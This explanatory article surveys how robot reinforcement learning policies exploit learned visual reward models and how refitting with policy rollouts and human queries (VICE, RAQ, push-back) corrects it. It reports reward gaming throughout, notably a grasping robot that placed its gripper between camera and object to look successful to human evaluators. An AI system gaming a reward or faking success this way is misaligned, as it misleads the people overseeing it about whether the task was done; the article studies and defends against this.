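# Refitting a robot's visual reward model during training, with policy rollouts as negatives and human queries

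## How a learned visual reward is exploited, and how the correcting loop works

A visual reward model is a neural network that scores images or video of a robot by how well the robot is doing its task. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which the robot acts, receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise its scores.

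Without a learned visual reward model, someone who wants a robot to drape a cloth over a box has to write a program that recognises a well-draped cloth or fit the workspace with sensors. For *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) could instead start from 80 images of the finished job. But training the robot raises the model's score, and the score can rise while the cloth lies in a heap. A common remedy is refitting, which means training the reward model further on data from the robot's own attempts while the robot is still learning.

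### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A robot's policy is the learned rule that chooses its actions. At each step, the policy takes in an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. A rollout is one recorded attempt, as a sequence of observations and actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world at one moment, from the observation, which may leave things out. Robotics papers often ignore the difference and call a camera image a state. This is usually harmless, but one well-known failure occurs because a camera cannot see behind a gripper.

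The reward is a number attached to each step. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to maximize the expected total reward over a rollout, and the algorithm has no other information about the task. When the reward comes from a neural network, the network's output therefore defines the task the policy is trained to do.

An on-policy algorithm, as OpenAI's *Part 2* defines it, updates the policy only with data that the latest version of the policy collected. An off-policy algorithm can use data from any point in training, which it keeps in a replay buffer. On-policy training tends to be more stable, but off-policy training learns more from each attempt, which matters when attempts take up time on a physical robot. Singh and colleagues chose off-policy training and trained each task in one to four hours. Once the reward model starts to change, however, the buffer can fill up with experience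 that carries out-of-date rewards.

### Three kinds of visual reward model

A success classifier outputs the probability that an image shows the task completed. It is trained on images labeled "success" or "failure", and a person usually supplies the success images. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability as the reward. A 1% probability of success gives a reward of about −4.6 and a 99% probability gives about −0.01, so the reward often rises gradually as the robot nears the goal.

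Progress estimators score how far along a task is. One of them, ReWind, learns from videos of successful robots. Its target is *t*/*T* for frame *t* of a *T*-frame video, and zero for every frame of an artificially spoiled video. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared ReWind and two other recent models with human judges on real robot videos. The models put a pair of rollouts in the same order as the judges 72 to 77% of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% of the time on tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot pours nuts past the edge of a plate, and two of the models keep raising the reward as the nuts spill. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures in the training data, since robotics datasets mostly keep expert demonstrations and filter out the rest.

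A preference model learns from comparisons. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and training looks for a reward that would explain the choices. In the version of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, if the model's rewards add up to R₁ over one clip and R₂ over the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

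exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Totals of 3 and 1 give about 88%. Only the difference between totals matters here, so the model doesn't need an absolute standard of success.

Every kind of reward model learns from a limited set of examples but returns a number for any image, including images unlike any of those examples.

### Why a classifier trained once fails

Suppose a robot arm can reach 100,000 different failure states, and a success classifier mistakes 0.1% of them for successes. The classifier is excellent by ordinary standards, but it still has 100 false positives. A policy that visited the failure states uniformly at random would reach a false positive about once in a thousand attempts, so these errors would matter little.

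Training makes the policy visit some states more than others. A rollout that happens to end in a false positive earns a high reward, and the next update makes the actions that led there more likely. Most of the 100 false positives may be hard to reach physically, but one that the policy can reach reliably is enough. If the trained policy ends 90% of its rollouts there, the classifier is now wrong about 90% of the rollouts it scores, even though its weights haven't changed. The 0.1% error rate was correct for the old mix of states but doesn't predict the error rate on the new one. Exploitation means that the policy's learned reward rises because it reaches false positives without completing the task.

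This example also makes the optimistic assumption that errors are scattered evenly. Singh and colleagues point out that a policy can reach states unlike those the classifier was trained on, where its output is least reliable. They say that ruling out exploitation in advance would require failure examples covering the whole state space. When the classifier was trained only once, their robot failed every trial of pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth and shelving a book, but it learned all three tasks when the classifier was refitted during training. Preference models have the same weakness. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy later drifted to states unlike those in the comparisons, and the model captured only part of the true reward.

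Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula for the shift. Take training that raises the reward *r* but penalises departure from the starting policy, with a number β setting the weight of the penalty. The best policy under that arrangement multiplies the starting share of each rollout by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the shares add up to one. Now put the example through it. Say that 0.1% of the starting policy's rollouts end in a false positive with reward 1, and that all the others are failures with reward 0. At β = 0.2, false positives make up about 13% of rollouts. At β = 0.1 they make up about 96%. (For the full training of a large policy the formula is only a first approximation, because such training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed.)

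This can happen even when a false positive scores lower than real success. Under gentle optimisation, a type of rollout becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average of the rollouts it competes with. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model whose weights they held fixed. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all rollouts 0.32, because most failures made no progress and scored low. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the simulator's own record of task completion served as the reward, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3%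 of trials with the starting policy to 24.2% with the policies trained on Robometer.

So a rising success rate does not prove that exploitation is absent. The cruder form, in which the policy never succeeds, also still occurs. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to judge from video whether a simulated arm had completed a nut-assembly task. Such models often classify the task as complete when the arm has only picked up the nut. Across five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

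### The gripper and the camera

In the best-known case, the error began with the human evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects, with a reward model that learned from people's choices between clips of its behaviour. The robot instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI then drew thick white lines in the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

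A gripper holding a ball can look nearly the same on camera as a gripper hovering in front of the ball. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use a simulated case of this to distinguish two sources of error in a learned reward. The human feedback may be wrong, or the reward model may generalise badly from correct feedback. Further feedback can correct exploitation of the second kind. In the gripper case, more answers from the same people looking through the same camera would presumably have confirmed the mistake, but changing the image helped.

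### The correcting loop

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as three processes that run at the same time: the policy produces rollouts, people compare clips from them, and the reward model is refitted to the answers. Broken down a little further, and with a step added for stored experience, the loop goes like this:

1. **Collect rollouts.** The current policy acts, on a robot or in a simulator, and the current reward model supplies the reward.
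2. **Choose states.** The algorithm picks states or clips from the new experience. Training runs produce tens of thousands of states, far more than anyone could check.
3. **Label them.** A person answers a question about each one, or a rule assigns the label automatically.
4. **Refit.** The reward model trains further on the enlarged set of labels. If this works, the score of the false positive that the policy has been reaching goes down.
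5. **Relabel stored rewards.** A replay buffer may still hold the old, high score for that false positive, and the policy would go on learning from it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore recompute every stored reward after each refit, while Singh and colleagues store experience without rewards and compute them on use. On-policy algorithms have no such store and can skip the step.
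6. **Continue training.** The policy trains on the corrected reward, and the loop returns to the first step.

In the example with 100 false positives, the loop only has to find the one the policy is now reaching, then whichever one training leads to next. Many of the 100 may never come up. Not needing to find them all is the main advantage of refitting over collecting a complete set of failures beforehand. The risk is that each refit also changes the scores of other images, so correcting one false positive may create another.

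Versions of the loop differ mainly in three choices, and the biggest is who labels the images. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents VICE, in which nobody does. The algorithm treats every state the current policy produces as a failure, called a policy-generated negative. Singh and colleagues add active queries, in which a person sees a selected image and answers whether it shows success. Christiano and colleagues use preference queries, which ask a person which of two clips is better.

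The choice of states to label depends partly on where the labels come from. Automatic labels require no human effort, so an algorithm can use everything the policy has done. A person has limited time to label states, so Singh and colleagues ask only about the highest-scoring state since the last query, reasoning that only a high-scoring state can be a false positive. Christiano and colleagues train several reward models and ask about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most.

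Designers must also decide whether to keep old data. The original VICE contrasts the success examples with fresh rollouts only, whereas Singh and colleagues draw failures from the whole replay buffer. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones would carry enough weight. Discarding old failures risks letting a corrected false positive return, but if they are all kept, a growing share of the reward model's training covers behaviour the robot dropped long ago.

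Researchers still disagree on four questions about this loop. Does refitting a reward model during training produce better policies than using a broadly trained model with fixed weights? Is it safe to label the policy's rollouts as failures without checking them, given that a learning policy will eventually succeed? Does alternating between training the policy and refitting the reward model lead to a correct reward, or can it keep replacing one error with another? And how many human labels does a robot need to learn a task?

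## The case for treating the policy's own rollouts as failures

A success classifier needs failures to learn from, and the most useful ones are hard to think of beforehand. In *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots tasks such as fitting a memory module into its slot, an operator collects examples for each task by steering the robot through short rollouts and holding down a button whenever the image shows success. This yields about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted, sits crooked or touches the wrong slot. The classifier's weights then stay fixed while the policy trains, so if the policy finds a near miss that the operator didn't think of and the classifier accepts it as success, nothing corrects the error.

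Exploitation produces the missing failures automatically. A policy that has found a false positive keeps returning to it, so its rollouts fill up with images of the state that the classifier gets wrong. The robot already records these images, and labelling them all "failure" takes no human time. Luo and colleagues attribute the wrong-drawer problem to the scores that the reward model gave the policy's own failures, and this method adds images of those failures to the training set. Singh and colleagues point out that a method that learns only from human answers leaves nearly all of the robot's data unused, because a few dozen queries cover barely 0.1% of the states in a training run.

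*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compares four other sources of failures: a person moving the arm by hand, human videos, simulations built from real scenes, and rollouts of a pretrained policy. All four sets exist before the policy trains against the reward model, so they can miss a false positive that becomes common only during that training.

Treating every rollout as a failure mislabels the ones that succeed. This hardly matters early in training, because nearly every rollout fails, but it matters much more once the policy is good.

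### How VICE arrives at its negatives

In VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, a person first supplies success examples. In the original version each example pairs a state in which the task is complete with the action taken there. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the algorithm records the states and actions.
2. A network called the discriminator trains to tell the success examples (label 1) from the recorded samples (label 0).
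3. The policy trains on a reward computed from the discriminator's output.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for robotic reinforcement learning, compares treating the policy's rollouts as failures to training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The policy corresponds to the generator and the reward classifier to the discriminator.

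Labelling every sample "failure" looks like a rough guess, but Fu and colleagues have a derivation for it. They look for the model under which the success examples are most probable. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for a state and action *x*, and let the model's probability of *x* be exp(*f*(*x*))/*Z*. The number *Z* is the total of exp(*f*) over all possible states and actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The weights should then move in the direction

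(average of ∇*f* over success examples) − (average of ∇*f* over samples from the model),

where ∇*f* is the change in weights that raises a score fastest. The first term raises the scores of the success examples. The second comes from *Z*, and it lowers the scores of samples drawn from the model, which are mostly states and actions that score high at the moment. Random failures would be poor substitutes, since most of them score low already.

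Drawing samples directly from the model is impractical because there are far too many possible images to score. But reinforcement learning already trains a policy to reach high-scoring states, so Fu and colleagues use the policy's states and actions as the samples. A false positive that the policy can reach is a problem because it scores high, and that same high score leads the policy to it and so places it among the negatives.

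The discriminator has a fixed form,

*D*(*s*, *a*) = *p*(*s*, *a*) / (*p*(*s*, *a*) + π(*a*|*s*)),

where *p* is exp(*f*) and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*. The reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*). Since *D*/(1 − *D*) equals *p*/π, this simplifies to log *p* − log π. The first part pays for states and actions that resemble success. The second pays for less predictable actions, which discourages the policy from settling early on a single behaviour. Fu and colleagues show that raising this reward also brings the policy's behaviour closer to the model's distribution, so the policy becomes a better source of samples as it trains.

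The algorithm only approximately matches the derivation. The formula for *D* contains the probability of the action but not of the state, as though the policy visited all states equally often, but the samples come only from states the policy visits. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this biases the negatives.

### A look-alike state in numbers

Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster, and a mug just in front of the coaster looks nearly the same on camera. None of the success examples shows this look-alike, but a neural network gives similar images similar scores, so it scores the look-alike as if some of them did. Suppose the effective density of positives is 0.1 at the look-alike and 0.9 at real success.

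To keep the arithmetic short, leave actions out and let the discriminator train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, as the algorithm in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does. The best possible *D* for an image is then the density of positives divided by the sum of that density and the policy's own. The reward becomes

log(density of positives / density of the policy's visits).

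Early in training, the policy visits the look-alike with density 0.01. The discriminator's output there is 0.1/0.11, or 91%, and the reward is log 10 = 2.3. This high reward trains the policy to visit the look-alike more often. By the time the density reaches 0.8, refitting has lowered the output to 0.1/0.9, or 11%, and the reward to log 0.125 = −2.1. Without refitting, the reward would still be 2.3 however often the policy visited the look-alike.

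Real success still earns a high reward. If 1% of the policy's images show the mug on the coaster, the reward for those images is log 90 = 4.5. The reward gap between real success and the look-alike has grown from 2.2 at the start to 6.6.

A negative reward does not by itself drive the policy away from the look-alike, though, because the effect depends on the rewards for the alternatives. Suppose the arm is idle in the remaining 19% of images, and the density of positives there is 0.0001. The reward for idling is then about −7.5, much worse than the look-alike's −2.1. The policy still has to come across real success, or something closer to it, before it can learn to move away from the look-alike.

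The same formula also lowers the reward for real success as success becomes common. If the policy's visits matched the positives exactly, every reward would be log 1 = 0. The policy would then still visit the look-alike a tenth of the time, unless refitting had also trained the network to distinguish the two images. Training may not reach this balance.

### The 2018 experiments

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. They mainly compared it with an offline classifier, trained once to separate the success examples from states that a random policy had visited. They also trained policies on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The last three columns below give the final distance to the goal, averaged over the five runs, so lower is better.

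| Task | Observations | Success examples | Offline classifier | VICE | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: steer a point to a goal | Overhead camera image | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant: walk a four-legged robot to a goal | Joint angles and coordinates, no images | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher: push a cylinder with a robot arm | Camera image, joint angles and velocities | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

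These figures are for Fu and colleagues' ALL query, which requires success at every time step. The ANY query requires success at least once per rollout. VICE also finished closer to the goal than the offline classifier under that query, with final distances of 0.23 versus 0.37 on Maze, 0.62 versus 3.93 on Ant and 0.11 versus 0.25 on Pusher. The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the offline classifier it barely got closer under the ALL query and ended up farther away under the ANY query.

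Ant has the most dramatic results, but it didn't use images. Of the two tasks that used a camera, Maze is weak evidence because the two methods differed by only 0.15, while the spread across runs was 0.19 for VICE and 0.29 for the classifier. Pusher is much stronger evidence because the spread was only 0.01 for both methods and the offline classifier failed to solve the task.

VICE did better on Ant and Pusher than a reward based on the true outcome. That reward is zero everywhere outside the goal region, so it gives the policy no guidance until the policy happens to get there, whereas VICE's reward can rise along the way. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that used the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder, which a robot outside a simulator usually doesn't have.

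The offline classifier was a fairly weak baseline. A random policy rarely comes near the goal, so this classifier had probably seen few near misses. The experiments show that the learning policy's rollouts make better negatives than random behaviour does, but they don't compare VICE with a classifier that has hand-picked near misses in its training data, like the one in *PAKT*. It would also be hard for a person to collect 10,000 success examples on a physical robot.

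### Learning from stored rollouts

Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to physical robots. The original VICE needs millions of steps, so they switched to soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and therefore take their negatives from the replay buffer.

Strictly speaking, old samples need importance weights, which adjust each sample's influence according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. Singh and colleagues omit the weights, citing earlier work that found adversarial methods of this kind can work without them in theory and in practice.

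Drawing negatives from the buffer makes the reward slower to correct exploitation, but the correction lasts longer. Suppose half the buffer dates from when the policy visited the look-alike with density 0.01, and half from when the density was 0.8. The average density is 0.405, so the reward at the look-alike is −1.4, instead of the −2.1 that recent rollouts alone would give. If the policy then avoids the look-alike for as long as each of those periods, the density in the buffer is still 0.27 and the reward is −1.0. Fresh rollouts would contain no look-alikes by then, so a discriminator trained only on them could let the reward rise again.

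The formula for *D* also needs an action for every example, but a photograph of a neatly draped cloth doesn't include a motor command. Singh and colleagues therefore draw an action from the current policy for each success image. They argue that this leaves the end point of training unchanged, because by then the policy's actions should match an expert's. The reward is just the score *f*(*s*), since soft actor-critic already adds the −log π term.

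In simulation, off-policy VICE started from 10 success images per task. It learned to push a mug onto a coaster in all five runs and to open a cabinet door in some of them. With a classifier trained only once, all but one run failed to open the door. On the physical robot, with 80 success images per task and 10 test trials each, off-policy VICE succeeded in 100% of trials at draping a cloth, 60% at shelving a book and 0% at pushing the mug. The classifier trained once had failed every trial, so policy-generated negatives alone greatly improved results on the cloth and book tasks. They made no difference on the mug task, where the robot succeeded only when a person also answered queries.

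*REBOOT* (Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues, 2023) later used VICE on a four-fingered robot hand with 16 joints. With 400 success images per task, the hand learned to turn a three-pronged object into a chosen pose with a success rate of about 80%. *REBOOT* also reused experience from earlier tasks. The new task's classifier would have given nearly all of this experience a negligible reward, so experience with other objects was exempt from reward relabelling and kept the rewards from its own task's classifier.

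*CounterAlign* (2026) applies a modified form of the method to vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. One of its two discriminators learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the model's own. The negatives are new actions paired with existing expert images, and no robot moves during training, so *CounterAlign* cannot collect the look-alike images that matter in the mug example.

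### Keeping the classifier smooth

Refitting on the policy's rollouts can produce a classifier that separates them from goal images too well to give a useful reward. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) explains that telling the two sets of images apart is easier than reaching the goal, especially early in training. A classifier that separates them perfectly gives every failure a very low score, so the policy has little information to learn from about which failures came closer to success.

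Singh and colleagues address this with mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of examples. Take two images *s*₁ and *s*₂ with labels *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a random number λ between 0 and 1. The classifier trains on

blended image = λ*s*₁ + (1 − λ)*s*₂

blended label = λ*y*₁ + (1 − λ)*y*₂.

If *s*₁ is a success example, *s*₂ is a policy-generated negative and λ is 0.7, the classifier's input is an image in which each pixel is a blend of 70% *s*₁ and 30% *s*₂, and its target is 0.7. Training on many such blends makes the output change gradually between the two classes. The parameter α controls how strongly the images are blended. At α = 1, the value Singh and colleagues tried, every λ is equally likely, and larger values of α make values of λ near one half more likely.

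In their simulated experiments, mixup helped greatly with opening the door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt the pushing task. Hu and colleagues found that VICE needed strong smoothing to stay stable on images. They combined mixup with a gradient penalty, an extra loss that keeps the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its input close to 1. *Self-Improving Robots* uses mixup, random crops and shifts of the images, and spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify differences between inputs.

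Smoothing probably has a drawback. The look-alike in the mug example was rewarded because it resembled the success images, and mixup extends reward to images that resemble them less. Near misses therefore score higher than they would under a sharper classifier, which helps when they are steps toward success but hurts when they don't lead there.

### Lowering progress estimates on rollouts

A flat "failure" label is coarse for a reward model that estimates progress. A robot that has gripped a drawer handle but not yet pulled has made some progress, yet the label would set its target to zero. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer correction called push-back.

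Their model looks at three frames from a video: a starting frame *i*, a current frame *j* and a goal frame *g*. On expert videos its target is the fraction of the way from start to goal,

|*j* − *i*| / |*g* − *i*|.

The model outputs a mean and a spread, and the reward is the mean minus 0.4 times the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. During reinforcement learning, the model keeps training on the expert videos and also trains on frames from recent rollouts. If its current estimate for a rollout frame is μ, its new target is 0.9μ.

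Suppose each round of training reaches its target. The estimate for an image unlike anything in the expert videos falls from 0.8 to 0.72, then to 0.65, and after seven rounds to 0.38. An image that also occurs in the expert videos has two different targets. If they count equally and the expert target is 1, the estimate settles at 0.91, which is halfway between 1 and nine tenths of the estimate itself. VICE lowers the estimate further in the same situation, giving an image that is equally common among positives and negatives a success probability of 50%.

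Ayalew and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 100 expert videos per task, 1.5 million training steps and five runs per method. In the drawer-opening and hammering tasks, it earned more reward than any of the five other methods after a tenth of the training steps. In the door-opening and peg-insertion tasks, almost all the other methods failed completely.

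That comparison is weak evidence about push-back itself, because two of the rivals, GAIL and Rank2Reward, also train a classifier to separate expert data from the policy's own. Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back more directly in an ablation that removed it and kept everything else. Performance dropped markedly on door opening and hammering, but the model still beat every rival on drawer opening and reaching for a point. The benefit of push-back seems to depend on the task, and much of the method's strength comes from the progress estimate.

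On the reaching task, push-back may have done harm. The policy reached its peak success rate within the first tenth of training, after which its return declined, more with push-back than without. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction kept penalising a policy that already behaved much like the expert. The arithmetic above makes this plausible. If successful rollouts make goal-like frames nine times as common in the rollout data as in the expert data, the estimate for those frames settles near 0.53 instead of 0.91. Ayalew and colleagues suggest varying the factor of 0.9 during training as a possible improvement.

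Their experiments on a physical arm do not test push-back, because the reward model's weights stayed fixed there.

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) applies the idea to a robot that learns several tasks in sequence. It pulls the estimates on rollout frames towards a distribution with mean zero and a wide spread, which represents "no progress, low confidence", whereas the original rule reduces each estimate by a tenth. The wide spread keeps the pull on each estimate weak, and a separate weight sets how much the pull counts relative to the expert videos. The reward at each step is the change in estimated progress since the previous step. Over a whole rollout, the intermediate estimates largely cancel, so the total depends mostly on the estimate for the final frame, and a false positive there would be especially harmful.

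After training on three simulated tasks, ProgAgent succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at pressing a button, 73.5% at opening a door and 72.6% at closing a window, compared with 43.1%, 54.8% and 61.7% for Rank2Reward. But ProgAgent also has components that help it remember old tasks, and its lead over other methods built for learning tasks in sequence was small. One of them scored 98.5% on the button and another scored 72.4% on the window.

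The ablation is again the more direct evidence. When Tan and colleagues removed push-back, success on the window task and average performance across the tasks both fell substantially. They attribute this to false positives in states the expert videos did not cover. The result comes from one sequence of three simulated tasks. The abstract mentions trials on a real robot, but the paper reports no results from them and lists the move from simulation to physical robots as an open challenge.

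## The case for asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Negatives from policy rollouts give the classifier more examples of failure but no new examples of success. In the robot study by Singh and colleagues, off-policy VICE failed every trial of a mug-pushing task. The robot learned the task when a person also answered 25 yes-or-no questions about images from its rollouts.

Singh and colleagues' training runs on the physical robot lasted between 6,200 and 25,000 time steps, each with its own camera image. A person could check only a tiny share of these images, so it matters a lot which ones they see. Singh and colleagues pick the image that the classifier scores highest. An earlier method also considered the reward model's uncertainty.

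### Rating whole rollouts

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, had a person rate rollouts on a scale from −1000 to 1000. They preferred ratings to comparisons because a choice between two rollouts conveys only one bit of information. Psychological experiments suggest that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits when they judge a simple stimulus.

Human ratings are noisy, so the reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm looks for the one most worth rating. One of the rules that Daniel and colleagues tested picks the rollout with the highest probability of beating the best one rated so far:

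Φ((μ − *b* − ξ) / σ),

where *b* is the value of that best rollout, ξ is a small constant and Φ converts the result into a probability under a bell curve. Suppose *b* is 600 and ignore ξ. A rollout with a predicted rating of 580 and a standard deviation of 10 has a 2% chance of beating it. A rollout with a predicted rating of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 has a 16% chance, so the algorithm would show the person that one, despite its lower prediction.

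The algorithm then queries the person only if σ is more than λ times the estimated noise in the ratings. On a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries and moderately reduced performance.

Daniel and colleagues also trained a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a box weighted with metal bars. Each of three trials had 150 rollouts, and the hand learned a good grasp every time, after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed more because a thumb joint broke down after about 80 rollouts. The hand then had to find a different grasp, and the number of queries jumped because the reward model was uncertain about the unfamiliar results. In another trial, the hand learned to grasp a pestle using only the ratings from the first trial with the box.

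That reward model took fingertip forces as input, not images. A Gaussian process of this kind assumes that inputs close together should have similar ratings, which is plausible for a few forces but much less so for the raw pixels of two camera images. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), a journal version, kept the ratings and added another rule for choosing queries.

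### Reinforcement learning with active queries

Singh and colleagues replaced the ratings with yes-or-no answers, which they consider easier to give, and the Gaussian process with a neural network that takes images. They call the basic method RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active queries:

1. A person supplies labelled images, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The policy trains for a fixed number of steps, with the classifier supplying the reward.
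3. The algorithm finds the highest-scoring image recorded since the last query and shows it to the person.
4. The person answers whether the image shows success, and the image joins the classifier's training set with that label.
5. The classifier trains further on the enlarged set, and the process returns to step 2.

The interval between queries stays the same throughout a run. Singh and colleagues chose it based on the expected length of training and the number of questions they were willing to answer.

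Active learning, the study of how to pick examples for labelling, more commonly selects the example the classifier is least certain about. In the mug task, suppose the classifier gives a 50% probability of success to a mug halfway onto the coaster and 92% to the look-alike just in front of it. The usual rule would pick the halfway mug, because 50% is the most uncertain prediction possible. But the reward is log 0.5 = −0.69 for the halfway mug and log 0.92 = −0.08 for the look-alike, so training draws the policy to the look-alike. A "no" about the look-alike would lower the score that the policy is exploiting, whereas an answer about the halfway mug might not change it.

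Singh and colleagues ask about the highest-scoring states mainly because they want to stop exploitation, which doesn't require a classifier that is accurate everywhere. Exploitation comes from false positives, and only a high-scoring image can be one. They add that failures are easy to collect in most tasks, so a person asked about doubtful images will mostly be confirming more failures. They also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain of and found that this did not work very well, but they give no figures.

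The rule can miss some false positives. It selects only the highest-scoring image in each interval, so once the policy sometimes succeeds, real successes can be selected every time. A false positive that always scores slightly lower would then never be shown to the person. In the drawer experiment with Robometer, successes and wrong-drawer failures had nearly the same average score. Their scores would presumably overlap enough for some queries to show a wrong-drawer failure, but with a narrower spread of scores, the error could go undetected for a whole run.

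Queries about the highest-scoring states are also unlikely to include successes that the classifier wrongly scores low. If none of the success images shows a book in the left-hand slot of a shelf, the classifier may give that outcome a low score, and the person may never get to confirm it as a success. This kind of error can keep the policy from learning a good solution, although it doesn't create a false reward for the policy to exploit.

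### What a "no" adds in VICE-RAQ

VICE-RAQ adds human queries to off-policy VICE. At fixed intervals, the person again sees the highest-scoring new image and says whether it shows success. If they say yes, the image joins the success examples. Otherwise nothing is added, because VICE already treats every recorded state as a failure.

In plain RAQ, asking about the highest-scoring image can help by exposing a false positive or by finding a success. It helps VICE-RAQ only when it finds a success, though the highest-scoring image is a sensible place to look for one. The main justification for choosing that image, that it may expose a false positive, therefore applies fully only to RAQ.

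An image that gets a "yes" also stays in the replay buffer, where the discriminator still treats it as a failure. At first, the positive label far outweighs the negative one. Suppose there are 81 success examples and 6,200 stored images, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The image then appears as a positive about 77 times as often as it appears as a negative, so its best possible score is nearly 99%. This advantage shrinks if the buffer fills with similar successes.

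By contrast, a false positive that the policy has reached only once is one of 6,200 negatives in VICE-RAQ, whatever the person answers. In RAQ, a "no" makes it one of perhaps a hundred labelled images, so it has far more influence. VICE-RAQ doesn't use the fact that someone has checked the image. Giving confirmed failures extra weight would be simple and might help early on, before the policy has exploited the same error often enough to put many copies of it into the buffer.

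New success images matter because the original VICE uses a fixed set. With few examples, the network can overfit, learning incidental details of those images instead of what success looks like. Singh and colleagues say that VICE sometimes needs several thousand examples to prevent this. Success images from rollouts may be especially useful because they show success as the robot produces it, with the arm wherever the policy leaves it. The discriminator can't classify such an image as a negative merely because it looks like a rollout.

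### Results in simulation and on a robot

Singh and colleagues first compared the methods on three simulated tasks, with 10 success images per task and five training runs per method. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, open a cabinet door by 45 degrees, or lift a tennis ball to a point 20 centimetres above the table. The person answered a query every 25,000 time steps in the mug task, every 10,000 in the cabinet task and every 1,000 in the tennis ball task.

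On the pushing task, VICE-RAQ and off-policy VICE succeeded in all five runs, while RAQ succeeded in only some. On the door task, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success in every run, while RAQ and VICE each failed in some runs and did about equally well overall. VICE-RAQ had a large lead on the ball task, where VICE did slightly better than RAQ. A reward based on the true outcome, which gives the policy no guidance until it succeeds, failed in nearly every run on the door and in most runs on the ball.

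The robot study used 80 success images per task and 10 test trials for each final policy.

| Task | Training time | Queries | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE (off-policy) | Classifier trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | about 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | about 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book into a shelf | about 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

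Only VICE-RAQ and RAQ use queries. On the cloth task, either source of labels was enough by itself. On the other two tasks, only the combination worked reliably. RAQ alone did better than VICE on the mug task but worse on the book task. The mug result is striking because the 25 answers could add at most 25 images to the 80 VICE already had.

Ten trials give only a rough measure of a policy. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, and six out of ten with anything from 26% to 88%. If the VICE-RAQ and RAQ policies for the mug were equally good, a gap as large as 100% against 60% would occur about 9% of the time. The gaps between 100% and 0% are far too large to attribute to chance.

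Training is the larger source of uncertainty. Each percentage appears to describe a single trained policy, so more trials would measure that policy more precisely but show little about how often the method produces a good one. In simulation, RAQ and VICE succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the same task, so one unlucky run could account for a 0% or a 60% in the table. VICE solved simulated pushing in every run but failed completely on the physical mug, although training on the robot was also much shorter.

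VICE-RAQ is the only method that succeeded everywhere, in simulation and on the robot, which is good evidence that the two kinds of label work better together. There is weaker evidence for the query rule itself, because the experiments don't compare asking about the highest-scoring image with asking about a random one, or with giving VICE 105 success images at the start. All the robot results also come from the group that invented the method, using one type of arm in one laboratory. Singh and colleagues think a better rule could reduce the number of questions, and they suggest estimating the classifier's uncertainty. That would bring the method closer to that of Daniel and colleagues.

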